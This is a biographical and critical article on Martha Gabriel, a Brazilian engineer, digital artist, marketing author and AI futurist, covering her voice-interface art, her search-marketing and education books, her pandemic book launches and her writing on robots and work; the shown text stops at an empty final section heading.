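# Martha Gabriel: Brazilian engineer, digital marketing author and AI futurist

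## Engineering, web development and digital art, to 2012

Martha Gabriel is a Brazilian engineer, author, teacher and keynote speaker who became known in Brazil through her 2010 book *Marketing na Era Digital* ("Marketing in the Digital Age"). She now calls herself a futurist and teaches artificial intelligence to postgraduates at the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo (PUC-SP). In *Estratégias de lançamento de livros em um mundo pandêmico (2020-2022)*, a study of how she launched four books during the Covid-19 pandemic, Ferreira and Moreira (2023) describe her as a well-known name in marketing, innovation and technology. By 2010 she had already spent more than a decade building websites and several years making art for the internet, much of it under her longer name, Martha Carrer Cruz Gabriel.

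### Degrees

The Portuguese term *pós-graduação*, usually translated as "postgraduate", can mislead foreign readers of Gabriel's biographies because it covers two kinds of study. *Stricto sensu* study leads to a master's or doctorate and requires students to defend a dissertation or thesis before a committee. *Lato sensu* study consists of specialist or MBA-type courses that people take after a first degree and that lead to neither a master's nor a doctorate. The phrase "postgraduate in Marketing", which recurs in her English-language biographies of the 2000s, refers to a specialist course.

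Her first degree is in engineering, from the State University of Campinas (Unicamp). Ferreira and Moreira specify civil engineering, while her own biographies from the period list only "engineering", without a year. The earliest date in those biographies is 1985, for an award from the Institute of Engineering of São Paulo listed in her workshop biography for the International Symposium on Electronic Art (ISEA). She was then 22 or 23 if she was born in 1962, the year given in the catalogue of the Mostra 3M de Arte Digital, a 2012 exhibition that included her work.

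*The Aural Of Art* (Dee-Marie, 2006), an interview for the digital art website Renderosity, gives the clearest account of Gabriel's route from engineering to art. She said computers were her "first love", but once she started working with them, the obsession with new technology and too little attention to human factors bothered her. She took a *lato sensu* course in marketing at ESPM, a São Paulo school of advertising and marketing, and some years later another in graphic design at Belas Artes, the School of Fine Arts of São Paulo. She had finished both by May 2005, when Turbulence, an American website for internet art, circulated a short biography of her in *Turbulence Spotlight* (Green, 2005).

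Gabriel took her master's and doctorate at ECA/USP, the School of Communications and Arts of the University of São Paulo. She was still working on the master's in May 2005. By December 2006 she was speaking of the dissertation in the past tense, and Dee-Marie counted art among her degrees, so Gabriel probably finished the master's between those dates. The dissertation was about voice interfaces, which let people use a computer by speaking and listening. The biographies differ slightly in how they describe the subject, and they omit the title. According to the ISEA biography, a summary was published by LABS, an abstracts service connected with the art and technology journal *Leonardo*.

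Her doctorate, in arts, followed in 2012. Her biographies list no degree in computer science, and her formal training in engineering ended with her first degree. Ferreira and Moreira also mention executive education at MIT's Sloan School of Management, which is not a further degree. She seems to have learned web technology largely by building things with it.

### Web developer and teacher

Much of that building took place at NMD, a São Paulo web company where Gabriel was director of technology. Sources give its name variously as "NMD Internet & Multimedia" and "New Media Developers". According to Green, the company's sites in Brazil included those of the HBO, Sony and Warner Bros television channels and of Monica's Gang, a famous Brazilian children's comic. It is unclear when she left. The ISEA biography, which she wrote after her 2010 book and before finishing her doctorate, describes the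 job in the past tense, but the Mostra 3M catalogue still lists her as technology director in 2012.

The biographies also disagree about prizes. Green's text of May 2005 lists nine Internet Best Awards, a Brazilian prize, since 1998. *Voice Mosaic*, on Turbulence's own site, lists eleven from 1998 to 2005, as does the ISEA biography. The most likely explanation is that two more awards came later in 2005, but nobody states this. Green's wording also makes it unclear whether Gabriel or the company won the awards, whereas the later versions credit her personally.

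Alongside NMD, Gabriel taught at Universidade Anhembi Morumbi, a private university in São Paulo. In 2005 she taught "New Technologies" and "Marketing", and a contributor's note at Turbulence lists her in both the business school and the digital design programme. She also led an e-learning programme there, and in 2005 the university named her one of its top twenty professors. She still listed Anhembi Morumbi as an affiliation, along with the University of São Paulo, when she spoke at the 2009 ISEA symposium.

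These jobs paid for Gabriel's art. She told Dee-Marie that she did not know how to make a living as a digital artist on the web, since people could see the work without buying it, while she had to pay for servers, domain names and collaborators. She had come to art more or less by accident. After she gave a paper at a semiotics conference on anamorphosis (images so distorted that they look right only from one angle), an audience member invited her to submit something to a digital poetry exhibition. She declined, saying she was not an artist, but he insisted. She made a web poem called *Reflections in the Empty*, and the exhibition accepted it.

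After that she produced about one piece a year. She made *No War One World* with Aloice Secco and Cecilia Saito in response to the Iraq War. It is a war game that nobody can win, and each move brings up a quotation about war or peace. In *Inter.ferences* she let viewers rework the piece. Gabriel thought people got more involved in a work the more they contributed to it, and she took that idea furthest in a piece made almost entirely of their contributions.

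### Voice Mosaic

*Voice Mosaic*, which Gabriel launched in July 2004, is a web page of coloured tiles. Click on a tile and it plays a message that somebody left by telephone. Gabriel (2007), in *Voice Interfaces in Art*, a four-page paper for the human-computer interaction conference INTERACT, explains how a phone call became a tile:

1. The caller rang a number in Brazil or the United States, from a mobile or a fixed line anywhere in the world, and gave an access code.
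2. A voice gateway answered. This is a system that sits between the telephone network and a web application, recognising what callers say and reading the application's replies aloud. A recorded human voice welcomed the caller and a synthetic one gave the instructions.
3. The caller chose one of seven colours.
4. The caller recorded a message of up to 15 seconds, on anything at all.
5. The system stored the colour, the recording and the caller's phone number in a database, and the web page added a tile to the mosaic.

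Gabriel wrote the dialogue in VoiceXML, an open World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard that describes spoken exchanges roughly as HTML describes web pages. The developer specifies the prompts, the expected answers and what should happen after each, and any compatible gateway can run the result.

Most of the design follows from the limits of sound. Callers had to remember the colour options instead of seeing them on a screen, so Gabriel offered only seven. She based that number on George Miller's 1956 paper on short-term memory, which found that a person can hold about seven unrelated items in mind, give or take two. The 15-second limit kept each sound file under 100 kilobytes, so that visitors to the page would not wait too long for it to play. She mixed human and synthetic voices, and speaking and pressing keys, because she wanted callers to notice the difference.

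People could use the stored phone numbers to find their own tile or see every tile from one area code. The paper describes this only as a way to map where the voices came from and does not discuss privacy, although anyone who knew a person's number could presumably have looked up that person's message.

In *Voice Mosaic*, a note for the internet art archive Rhizome ArtBase, Gabriel (2007) wrote that the main intention was to "permit experimentation about adding 'mouths' and 'ears' to the internet", which had so far been "largely mute and deaf". Her artist statement for SIGGRAPH, the big annual computer graphics conference, is also titled *Voice Mosaic* but is more abstract. In it, she lists pairs such as old and new, art and science, and human and computer, and hopes that mixing them will make people more aware of dissolving boundaries. I find the "mouths and ears" version easier to connect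 with what a caller did.

Gabriel first went to SIGGRAPH in 2005, as a speaker on voice interfaces and the web. Chris Bregler, a member of the conference's papers advisory committee, encouraged her to submit the mosaic, and the Art Gallery at SIGGRAPH 2006 in Boston accepted it. She also gave a talk there on how she had made it, which the conference archive lists as Gabriel (2006), *Voice mosaic*. She told Dee-Marie that the mosaic had gathered about 300 tiles in its first two years and nearly 300 more in the week of the exhibition. Thousands of people visited the gallery, but most only listened, not realising that they could call and add a tile themselves.

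The 2007 paper gives a total of about 800, so more than a third of the messages came from a single week at a specialist conference. They included music, singing and declarations of love. Gabriel also noticed that engineers and other technical people were more reluctant than lay people to try the piece, though she gives no figures.

She also used the piece to argue that blind people could use the web by speaking and listening, and that people without a computer could reach it from any telephone, one of the cheapest devices in the world. Since VoiceXML was an open standard, other developers could build such services with the same tools. Gabriel told Dee-Marie that she was proudest of *Voice Mosaic* mainly for this reason.

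The mosaic is rather thin evidence for accessibility and digital inclusion. It showed that an ordinary phone call could put data on a web page, but the paper reports no trial with blind users or with people who lacked a computer. Someone with only a telephone could add a tile but needed a web browser to hear anyone else's.

In the 2011 chapter *Voice Interfaces in Art*, a longer version of the paper, Gabriel is more careful about what voice can do. She starts from three properties of speech. It vanishes once spoken, so the listener must remember it. It is invisible, so a system cannot keep a menu in view. It is also asymmetrical, because people speak faster than they type but listen more slowly than they read. In her example, a web form can show all the countries of Europe at once, while a voice system may have to ask for a region before asking for a country. The computer also sets the pace,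 and a user who loses control of the exchange may give up.

Drawing on the usability expert Jakob Nielsen, she concludes that for most purposes voice works best as an addition to the screen. It matters more for people who cannot see, cannot use a keyboard, have their eyes or hands busy, or have only a telephone. She cites a University of Maryland experiment in which voice control cut the time for some web tasks by about half, though the mouse remained easier for general browsing. The chapter repeats the 2007 count of 800 tiles. Its references were accessed between August 2004 and January 2006, so much of the research probably dates back to her master's.

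### From the telephone to transmedia

Gabriel's next pieces used the phone as a camera. *Sensitive Rose*, which she launched at the Nokia Trends event in São Paulo in November 2008, is a compass rose made of QR codes, the square barcodes that a phone can read. Participants scanned a code and responded on their phones, and the work mapped their desires onto a large screen, as Gabriel explained in *SENSITIVE ROSE*, her invitation to take part. The map consisted of codes, so nobody could read it with the naked eye. In 2008, her instructions had to begin with how to install a reader. In her ISEA workshop, Gabriel made a general case for the technique, arguing that a printed tag costs next to nothing and turns any object into a physical link to the web.

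Gabriel was still writing about voice in 2008. *Voice in Electronic Art* (Gabriel, 2008), presented at that year's ISEA symposium, traces artists' use of voice from whistles and blowing to speech recognition, and ends with *Voice Mosaic*. *Crystal Ball* (2009), the piece in the Mostra 3M, uses Google Images to turn the ten most discussed topics on Twitter at any moment into pictures, and has no voices. Gabriel built it with Cristina Mizushima and Richard Brochini. According to the catalogue, events feed the trends, which in turn influence events.

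In her doctoral thesis, *Arte transmídia na era digital* ("Transmedia art in the digital age"), Gabriel (2012) examines the process behind such work. Transmedia work unfolds across several media, each of which contributes a part, and she asks what new artistic and interactive possibilities it gains from digital environments. She accepts that transmedia is not new, but argues that everyday technology has multiplied the available media and interfaces and connected them to one another, creating both possibilities and difficulties in any field that involves communication, information or interaction.

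To support this, she analyses artworks that, in her view, could not exist outside the present transmedia environment, and she made four of her own as experiments. She does not name the four in the abstract. *Sensitive Rose* and *Crystal Ball* would fit the thesis's keywords, which include mobile, social media and search engines, but that does not establish that they are among the four.

Silvia Laurentiz presided over the examining committee. The supervisor normally does this at the University of São Paulo, so she was probably Gabriel's supervisor too. The other members were Lucia Santaella, Lucia Filgueiras, Milton Sogabe and Gilberto Prado. In her work on voice interfaces, Gabriel had cited Santaella's writing on sound and language. Prado's Digital Poetics Group showed an installation of moving mulberry trees in the same 2012 exhibition as *Crystal Ball*.

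## Digital marketing books, teaching and book launches, 2009 to 2022

Gabriel was also writing marketing books before she finished her doctorate. The first, *SEM e SEO: dominando o marketing da busca* ("SEM and SEO: Mastering Search Marketing"), came out in 2009, a year before *Marketing na Era Digital*. The earlier book covers how a company gets found on a search engine, and Gabriel was still using several of its ideas years later.

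### Search marketing

Okada and Souza (2011), two lecturers at the Federal University of Goiás, drew heavily on the 2009 book for their survey of digital marketing, *Estratégias de marketing digital na era da busca*. They take from it the central idea that search reverses the direction of marketing. Companies traditionally send their message out to consumers, but in what Gabriel calls the "age of search", consumers go looking for the company. Search marketing is a set of strategies for reaching potential customers at the moment they look for a product, a service or information.

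The reversal is less complete than it sounds. People had looked up plumbers in telephone directories for decades, and a company that pays for an advertisement beside the search results is still pushing its message at someone. Gabriel used figures to explain why a company should care about its place in the results. More than 90% of clicks went to the first ten results, about 70% of users gave up after the first page, and about 40% believed that the first ten companies listed were the market leaders. Okada and Souza repeat these figures without saying where she got them.

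In the title, SEM stands for search engine marketing and SEO for search engine optimisation. Gabriel uses SEM for everything a company does to promote its site through search engines, and SEO for the part of that work done on the site itself, in the text and structure of its pages. The rest is done elsewhere and ranges from public relations to sponsored links, which are advertisements that companies buy by bidding for each click.

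In Gabriel's account, two main factors decide where a page appears:

- **Keywords** connect the page with what the user types.
- **Relevance** is the importance that the search engine gives the page. Google expressed it as PageRank, on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 10. Each link from another page works roughly like a vote, but a link is worth more if it comes from an important page on a related subject.

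She also thought SEO was changing. What she called SEO 1.0 relied on technology alone and aimed for clicks and page views. SEO 2.0 added people and conversation, built links through social media, and measured success by sales, return on investment and brand strength.

The 2009 book also covers QR codes, which she had used in *Sensitive Rose* the year before. Okada and Souza list the advantages she saw, including free software and room for thousands of characters, compared with about 20 digits in a linear barcode. However, she noted that mobile broadband in Brazil was so expensive that it discouraged use. She later put QR codes in her printed books to link to online material, and Ferreira and Moreira call her a pioneer of this in Brazil.

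### *Marketing na Era Digital*

The 2010 book is much broader. Its subtitle is *conceitos, plataformas e estratégias* ("concepts, platforms and strategies"), and the distinction between platforms and strategies matters most for understanding the book. A platform is somewhere people do things online, such as a search engine or a social network, and a strategy is what a company decides to do there to reach a goal. Gabriel treats the study of a company's environment as one of the most important parts of marketing planning, to be done before steps such as opening a Twitter account.

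In *Em busca de conteúdo*, Carneiro (2012) asked Gabriel whether Facebook and Twitter were making SEO less important. She replied that search and social networks were complementary, and that people used them for different things at different times of the day. She cited figures from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, showing that 92% of people used search engines, 92% used email and 69% used social networks. When Carneiro asked which a company should pay for first, she wouldn't pick one, saying the choice should follow from a marketing plan that considered the company's audience, objectives and resources. She also called it a myth that social media campaigns were free or cheap, since they needed planning and skilled staff just as SEO did.

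Gabriel mentions restaurants in the interview, and a hypothetical one can illustrate this reasoning. Suppose a new restaurant with little money wants to attract nearby office workers for weekday lunches. Hungry people who don't know the area tend to search online, so the restaurant would start with search and create pages that use the words those people type. If the owner mainly wanted to keep in touch with regulars, a social network might be a better place to start.

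The two platforms also affect each other. If diners post links to the menu, those links and the visits they bring improve the restaurant's position in the search results. Gabriel told Carneiro that this had made it practically impossible to do SEO without social media. She quoted an estimate from SEOmoz, a search optimisation company, that links, traffic and social activity made up more than 35% of the factors behind a page's position, compared with 26% for keywords. Her 2009 definition of SEO was narrower, covering only work done on the site itself.

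The restaurant also could not aim for one fixed place in the results. Google was already using the location and search history of logged-in users, so two people who typed the same words could get different results. Gabriel expected search engines to increasingly answer questions directly. She advised companies to write around a topic and its related terms and to rely less on exact keywords.

Her other main point in the interview is that the public works out what a brand means from everything the company publishes and everything other people publish about it. She concluded that people, rather than the company, own the brand. This is plainly false of trademarks, but it is a sensible enough warning about reputation. Locaweb, a Brazilian web hosting company, published the magazine and also sponsored Gabriel's talks, so Carneiro was unlikely to press her.

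A second edition followed in 2020, from a different publisher, Atlas, and with a co-author, Rafael Kiso. Kiso is the founder and marketing director of mLabs, a platform for managing and analysing social media accounts. Ferreira and Moreira give the size of both editions:

| | First edition (2010) | Second edition (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Gabriel | Gabriel and Kiso |
| Publisher | Novatec | Atlas |
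| Pages | 424 | 556 |
| Chapters | 15 | 31 |

The number of chapters more than doubled while the page count grew by less than a third, so the average chapter shrank from about 28 pages to 18. Sixteen entirely new chapters of that length would fill nearly 290 pages, but the book gained only 132. Unless the new publisher fitted far more text on a page, Gabriel and Kiso must have cut or divided some old chapters as well as adding new ones. Ferreira and Moreira remark that marketing books often get new editions because the data and tools change constantly.

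Students soon began using the new edition. Silva (2021), an undergraduate thesis at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio Grande do Sul about a reality show by the cosmetics brand O Boticário, lists Gabriel and Kiso among the main authors it cites, along with Philip Kotler, probably the world's best-known marketing academic, and the media scholar Henry Jenkins.

### Business schools

Gabriel's teaching also moved towards business in these years. Carneiro introduces her as a coordinator and MBA teacher at HSM Educação and the Trevisan business school. MBAs are *lato sensu* courses, so most of her students wanted professional training rather than a research career.

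By July 2015 Gabriel's list of teaching posts was longer. A short blog profile by Barbosa (2015), *Martha Gabriel*, names HSM again, along with BSP, Alfa/FADISP and two programmes, Digicorp and FIA, that it connects with the University of São Paulo. It also calls her chief executive of her own firm, Martha Gabriel Consulting & Education. The profile gives no dates or subjects for the posts. She was probably teaching individual modules at most of the five institutions, since she was also running a company. An undated speaker profile, 4.events' *Martha Gabriel*, also lists her on the international faculty of CrossKnowledge, a corporate training company.

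### From marketing to education

She next wrote about teaching in *Educ@r: a (r)evolução digital na educação* ("Educ@te: The Digital (R)evolution in Education"), which was out by 2014. According to Barbosa, it was a finalist for the Jabuti Prize that year.

The Jabuti is Brazil's best-known book award. The Câmara Brasileira do Livro, the country's book trade association, created it in 1958, according to Vaz (2014) in *Prêmio Jabuti*. Publishers and authors entered about 2,300 titles a year between 2011 and 2014, according to the association's *Relatório de Gestão 2011-2014*, so being a finalist would be a distinction. The claim that Gabriel was a finalist may well be true, but the only evidence for it is promotional text. The 4.events profile repeats the claim and extends it to her later book on robots. Neither profile names a category or cites the prize's own lists, and both read like versions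 of a biography that a speaker supplies to organisers.

In 2023 Atlas published *Educação na era digital* ("Education in the Digital Age") and labelled it a second edition. It is most likely a revised and retitled *Educ@r*. If so, it gives a fair idea of the earlier book's argument, though some of the material on immersive technology and "futures literacy" (the skill of imagining several possible futures) may be new.

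*Educação na era digital* (Silva, Caliman and Wathier, 2025) summarises the main argument. When information was scarce, a teacher's value lay largely in having it and passing it on. Now students can find more than any teacher could tell them, and much of it goes out of date quickly. Gabriel concludes that the teacher should become an "interface" between students and this material, helping them find a way through it and paying attention to how each of them learns. The word comes from computing, where Gabriel had spent years designing interfaces.

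She expects what she calls active hybrid learning to prevail. In this model, learners direct much of their own study, choosing the time, place and depth, and learn partly in person and partly through software that adapts to their needs. She also warns that schools that keep their old methods will lose the attention of children who have made their own choices online since long before they started school.

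This is close to her marketing argument of 2009. Students now look for knowledge as consumers look for brands, so institutions that used to broadcast to them have to learn to be useful to people who can go elsewhere. The comparison has limits, because shoppers usually know what they want to buy, while beginners often can't tell what is worth learning. The idea of the teacher as interface partly answers this objection, since it keeps an experienced person between the student and the knowledge.

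The 2023 edition also covers the drawbacks, with one chapter on cyberbullying, trolling, security and distraction, and a final chapter on privacy, growing inequality and the risk of dehumanising education. Silva and colleagues call the book indispensable reading for teachers and school managers, but warn them not to treat it as a set of recipes. Their review is mostly descriptive and does not discuss whether the methods improve learning.

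### Four book launches, 2020 to 2022

During the pandemic, Gabriel tried out her marketing ideas on her own books. Ferreira and Moreira, who work on publishing at a federal technological institute in Belo Horizonte, studied four launches between March 2020 and July 2022 to learn how an author can attract attention when nobody can come to a bookshop. They reconstructed the launches from publicity and other related material, and presented the study at the 2023 congress of Intercom, the Brazilian society for communication research.

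Ferreira and Moreira do not report how many copies any of the four books sold. Their only sales figures are for the Brazilian book market as a whole, which can't show how a livestream affected one author's sales. They also write that sales in 2020 fell below those of the two previous years, but their figures are 44.4 million books in 2018, 30.62 million in 2019 and 42 million in 2020.

Gabriel and Kiso launched the second edition of *Marketing na Era Digital* on YouTube on 14 August 2020. After giving a talk, they used the broadcasting program StreamYard to bring buyers onto the screen one at a time. A screenshot of the three together replaced the usual photograph with the author. Instead of signing books, Gabriel came up with the *audiotógrafo*, or "audio autograph", a personal dedication that she recorded for each person who bought the book during the broadcast and sent by WhatsApp or email.

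Gabriel launched the second edition of *Você, eu e os robôs* ("You, Me and the Robots"), her book on work in a digital world, on YouTube on 17 April 2021. She posted copies to journalists and influencers in boxes with each recipient's name worked into the title. As a souvenir for people who had spent the evening at home, her team combined screenshots from the launch into a single picture and turned it into an NFT (non-fungible token), a unique entry on a blockchain that records who owns a digital item. Anyone can copy the picture, and a token is worth only what somebody will pay for it, so Ferreira and Moreira overstate the technology's merits when they write that nobody else can replicate an NFT and that it keeps its financial value for as long as the technology exists.

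Ferreira and Moreira say about a thousand people took part in each YouTube launch, which they think is probably more than a bookshop would have drawn. That seems likely, but they give no source for the number and don't say whether it counts live viewers or total views. Clicking on a video for a minute is not really comparable with crossing São Paulo to have a book signed. The saving on travel and hotels is easier to accept, even without figures.

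The third launch was the smallest and most experimental. *Trends: MKT na Era Digital* (2022) is an e-book on the future of marketing that Gabriel edited with Kiso and Luciano Kalil. They presented it to journalists and influencers on 18 April 2022 in a private room on Meta Horizon Workrooms, a virtual meeting service in which people with headsets sat around a table as avatars that copied their gestures. Each guest had received a box with a voucher for a free copy, instructions for claiming an NFT and a small illuminated model of the NFT. NFTs were among the trends in the book. The guests then spread the news through the press and their own social media accounts.

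Workrooms was too small for the YouTube audience. It held at most 50 people, no more than 16 of them in headsets, according to Road to VR's *Meta is Deleting ‘Horizon Workrooms’ Next Month as Metaverse Ambitions Cool* (2026). Meta discontinued it as a standalone app on 16 February 2026 and announced that it would delete all associated data. Road to VR connects the closure with deep cuts to Meta's spending on virtual reality, which also led the company to close three game studios. The choice of Workrooms worked as publicity in 2022, when the metaverse was in fashion, but it was a poor guide to where book launches were heading.

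Gabriel returned to an in-person event for the fourth launch, of *Inteligência Artificial: do zero ao metaverso* ("Artificial Intelligence: From Zero to the Metaverse"), at the Museum of the Portuguese Language in São Paulo on 1 July 2022. Visitors, still wearing masks, could buy a printed copy, talk to her and go out on the terrace overlooking Luz railway station. A banner carried a QR code for another commemorative NFT. To get it, visitors had to tag Gabriel in a social media post, which proved their attendance and advertised the book to their followers.

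## The book on robots and the turn to futurism, 2018 to 2021

Gabriel began to turn from marketing to futurism in 2018, four years before she launched her AI book at the museum. That year Atlas published the first edition of *Você, eu e os robôs*, which is about how digital technology affects people, at home as much as at work.

### Two editions

The first edition was subtitled *pequeno manual do mundo digital* ("a small manual of the digital world"). The second, in 2021, is subtitled *como se transformar no profissional digital do futuro* ("how to become the digital professional of the future"). The first subtitle could appeal to anyone who feels lost online, but the new one is aimed at people with a career to protect, largely the same people who took Gabriel's MBA courses. It also implies that the book will change them as well as inform them.

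The text probably changed less than the cover in the second edition. Pedro's review of a 2019 printing, *GABRIEL, Martha. Você, eu e os robôs*, quotes Gabriel's closing words from page 267. The bibliography of the second edition, which Gabriel finished updating on 19 March 2021, begins on page 269, which suggests that the main text is about the same length. Both editions have three parts on similar subjects, although the title of the second part changed from "Technology + Computers + Machines + Robots" to "the rise of digital beings". Lucia Santaella, who had sat on Gabriel's doctoral committee, wrote the preface to the first edition.

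Like the 4.events profile, Pedro, who teaches education at a university in Bauru, says the book was a Jabuti finalist but gives no year or category. A book published in 2018 would most likely have competed in 2019, but Gabriel's is not among the five finalists that PublishNews (2019) listed in each category that year. The list does include an introduction to applied artificial intelligence by Luciano Frontino de Medeiros.

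The book might still have competed in 2018, the year it came out, but the claim remains unconfirmed without a list that names the book.

### "You and I"

*Você, Eu e os Robôs* (Gabriel, 2021) is mostly about people. Its first part, "You and I: the humans", takes up nearly half the book, and the chapters on AI and robotics together fill only about thirty pages.

Her first chapter presents technology as both a blessing and a burden, and covers genetic engineering. The second chapter is about power, which in her view swings like a yo-yo between many people and few. According to Voitto's *Você, Eu e os Robôs*, a commercial summary of the first edition, Gabriel sees a paradox in social networks, which give everyone a voice but make each person harder to hear when everyone is talking. Meanwhile, a few companies own the equipment and software that carry these conversations, and they buy promising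 newcomers. Technology can also help both sides of a dispute. Uber gave passengers more power over taxis, and taxi drivers then used the same kind of technology to organise against Uber.

The next chapters deal with attention and knowledge. As information grows, more people have access to it, but filtering and understanding it takes more effort, and Gabriel warns of overload. She describes new knowledge as coming from copying, transforming and combining what already exists. This leads her to discuss copyright and Creative Commons, a set of licences that let authors permit some uses of their work in advance.

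Gabriel defines privacy as the ability to choose what to reveal, and to whom, in a particular context. At church, at work or at a party, people can see where they are and who is listening. Online, people in physical places with different rules can share one digital space, often with an audience they can't see. What they reveal leaves a record and can reach thousands of people. She concludes that digital environments are by nature bad for privacy, and advises people to think before posting, as they would before speaking in a room.

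That is sensible advice about posts, but it does little about data that companies collect in other ways. It is still a clear advance on her 2007 paper about *Voice Mosaic*, which did not discuss privacy.

The rest of the first part covers reputation, digital crime, habits and addictions, the generations that grew up with the internet, and ethics. Pedro reports that Gabriel cites research that links using several social networks to a higher risk of depression and predicts more memory problems among young people. Pedro's review does not identify the studies, so it is hard to tell whether they show that technology causes the harm or is only correlated with it.

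### "They"

In the second part, Gabriel argues that technology is changing at an exponential pace. She had already made this argument, and much of the one in the third part, in *O futuro do trabalho* ("The Future of Work") (Gabriel, 2015), an essay for a journal of the Belas Artes school. She wrote there that change accelerates because connected people collaborate and so innovate faster, and because each new technology helps them build the next one more quickly.

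She borrowed an illustration from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, in which thirty ordinary steps take a person to 30, while thirty exponential steps take them to a billion. The arithmetic is right if every step doubles the distance, since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion. Her evidence that society changes exponentially is weaker. She contrasts twentieth-century technologies, which took decades to reach 50 million people, with apps such as WhatsApp, which could add 50 million in a month. But an app's growth has to slow once most people with a phone have it, and quick adoption doesn't show that new technologies are being invented quickly.

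The book's longest chapter, at 44 pages, is about megatrends, the large-scale changes that Gabriel thinks can guide decisions even though nobody can predict the future exactly. She picks five: mobile technology, the data economy, real-time information, social connection and sustainability. Pedro adds that Gabriel thinks technologies of movement and communication, such as Uber and WhatsApp, change society most.

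Two shorter chapters introduce AI and robotics. *A nova configuração da relação homem-máquina no mundo do trabalho* (Boarini and Lazzareschi, 2025) quotes a line by Gabriel, which it dates to 2017, on why AI and data belong together. She compared big data without AI to a brain with memory but no processing capacity, and AI without big data to a brain that can process but has nothing to work on.

### "We": cybridism

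The third part, "We: the hybrid future", is about people and machines combining. Its main idea is cybridism (*cibridismo*), the state of living in physical and digital environments at once, with connected devices as extensions of the person.

Gabriel explains this with the two Portuguese verbs for "to be". *Estar* is mostly for passing states, and *ser* is for what someone or something is. A person who went online for an hour in the 1990s could say *estou conectado*, "I am connected" for the moment. Gabriel thinks people should now use *ser*, because connection has become part of what they are.

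Most of Gabriel's examples in the 2015 essay are from everyday life. People who keep their messages only in a webmail account feel incomplete when they lose the connection, and many have photographs that exist only on social media. People also remember where to find a fact instead of the fact itself, and Gabriel asks her readers whether they know the capital of Kazakhstan or would have to search for it. She also mentions the neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis's brain-controlled exoskeleton, which allowed a paraplegic man to kick a ball at the opening of the 2014 World Cup.

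Gabriel uses "cybridism" for things as different as missing one's email and moving one's legs with a machine. Including the familiar cases makes the more radical ones sound closer than they are.

In outline, Gabriel argues that people must combine with machines because technology grows exponentially, while culture changes more slowly and biology more slowly still. The gap between what technology can do and what an unaided brain can handle therefore keeps widening. In her view, owning more devices does not close it. People become more capable only when they build technology into their own thinking, as when someone works out a logic problem with pencil and paper. If they keep doing this, she reasons, their abilities can grow as fast as their tools improve.

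The essay includes a graph of the gap, with an exponential curve for technology and a straight line for the human brain, both starting together around 2000. It is unclear what the graph measures, since computers and brains have no obvious common unit, and nobody has shown that human brains grow steadily from year to year. The pencil is a better argument because it shows that even simple tools extend thought, but it does not show that people can keep up with an exponential curve. Gabriel had pointed out in her work on voice interfaces that people listen more slowly than they read, which a faster computer does not change.

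She also expects cybridism to divide people into those who master technology and those who serve it. She therefore sees technological skill as a condition of freedom, no longer just an opportunity.

The book becomes more speculative towards the end. Voitto's summary describes two possible paths. In one, people mix their DNA with computer code and become human-machine hybrids. In the other, accelerating change leads to a superintelligence that leaves material existence behind. Gabriel's last chapter covers the technological singularity and a future human whom she jokingly names *Homo whateverus*.

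### Jobs and skills

Gabriel bases her view of work on two changes, the first of which is automation. She compares digital technology with the steam engine because computers are taking over repetitive mental work, as machines once took over physical work. In 2015 she wrote that 47% of jobs had a high probability of going to computers within 10 to 15 years, and credited the figure to the Pew Research Center. It originally came from a 2013 estimate by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, which covered only the United States. They estimated which jobs computers could technically take over, not whether employers would replace the people doing them.

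The second change is what she calls technological disintermediation, the loss of people and companies that stand between a producer and a customer. Her examples include taxi agencies, which lose business to ride apps, and estate agents who only show clients a list of properties. A teacher who only passes on content is in the same position, which is why she wanted teachers to become "interfaces".

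"Disintermediation" is a slightly misleading word for this, because a ride app also stands between driver and passenger. Boarini and Lazzareschi point out that the company behind such a platform sets the price, handles the payment and takes a fee, while the worker lacks the protection of Brazilian employment law. Citing official figures published in 2023, they report that 2.1 million Brazilians do platform work and earn less than formal employees doing the same job. Gabriel's chapter on power, which describes a few companies controlling the infrastructure, fits these facts better than her account of disappearing middlemen.

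She expects the two changes to turn the job market from a pyramid into an hourglass, with many skilled, well-paid occupations at the top, many poorly paid ones at the bottom, and few remaining in between. Gabriel also uses the falling sand to warn people at the top that their knowledge will go out of date unless they keep renewing it. The image is less helpful to people at the bottom because it doesn't show them a way up.

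To stay up, she recommended three skills in 2015:

- **Critical thinking**, because by the time experts have analysed a change and explained it, the situation has moved on.
- **Creativity**, because old formulas do not solve new problems.
- **Connection**, with both people and technology, because ideas have become easy to find and hard to carry out.

Gabriel had added resilience by the first edition of the book. Pedro reports that she wanted people to apply these skills in work that calls for emotion, ethics and empathy. In the essay, she had named emotion as what was left for humans because computers could not "(yet)" manage it, and had listed the arts, sport and communication among the safest fields.

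She was wise to include the "yet," because a few pages earlier she had discussed whether people might fall in love with computers, and if they can, work that depends on emotional contact is not obviously safe. Communication has not proved very safe either. In a May 2025 report cited by Boarini and Lazzareschi, the International Labour Organization and a Polish research institute count cognitive tasks in the media among those most exposed to generative AI. Their overall forecast is milder than the 47% figure, with a quarter of the world's employment in potentially exposed occupations and most of those jobs transformed by AI rather than eliminated.

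### An objection from Aaron Benanav

The sociologist Aaron Benanav, who wrote *Automation and the Future of Work*, disputes that technology is the main reason good jobs are scarce. As Boarini and Lazzareschi summarise him, he accepts that automation will destroy more jobs but attributes the falling demand for labour to technical change in an increasingly stagnant economy. The result is persistent underemployment, with people stuck in too little work or poor work, rather than the sudden mass unemployment that forecasts of automation suggest.

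If Benanav is right, Gabriel's advice can help an individual without doing much for workers as a whole. A creative, well-connected applicant may get a job ahead of others, but the number of jobs stays the same. The same problem appears in one of her own examples, the Oakland Athletics, a baseball team with little money that used statistics to find undervalued players and outdo richer clubs. Other clubs then copied the method, and by her account a team now needs it just to compete.

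Gabriel does not answer this objection directly. The hourglass shows that she expects a lot of badly paid work, close to what Benanav describes, but she attributes it to technology and says little about economic growth. In the second edition, the section on the social transformation of work is about three pages long, compared with ten pages on essential skills.

She has a better answer to another of Boarini and Lazzareschi's points, that people need time to learn the skills to compete with machines. In the essay she proposes "levels of simplicity", small steps mastered one at a time, as a baby learns to sit, then crawl, then walk. This approach makes retraining less daunting, but it doesn't make retraining faster or address who should pay for it.

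### From consultant to futurist

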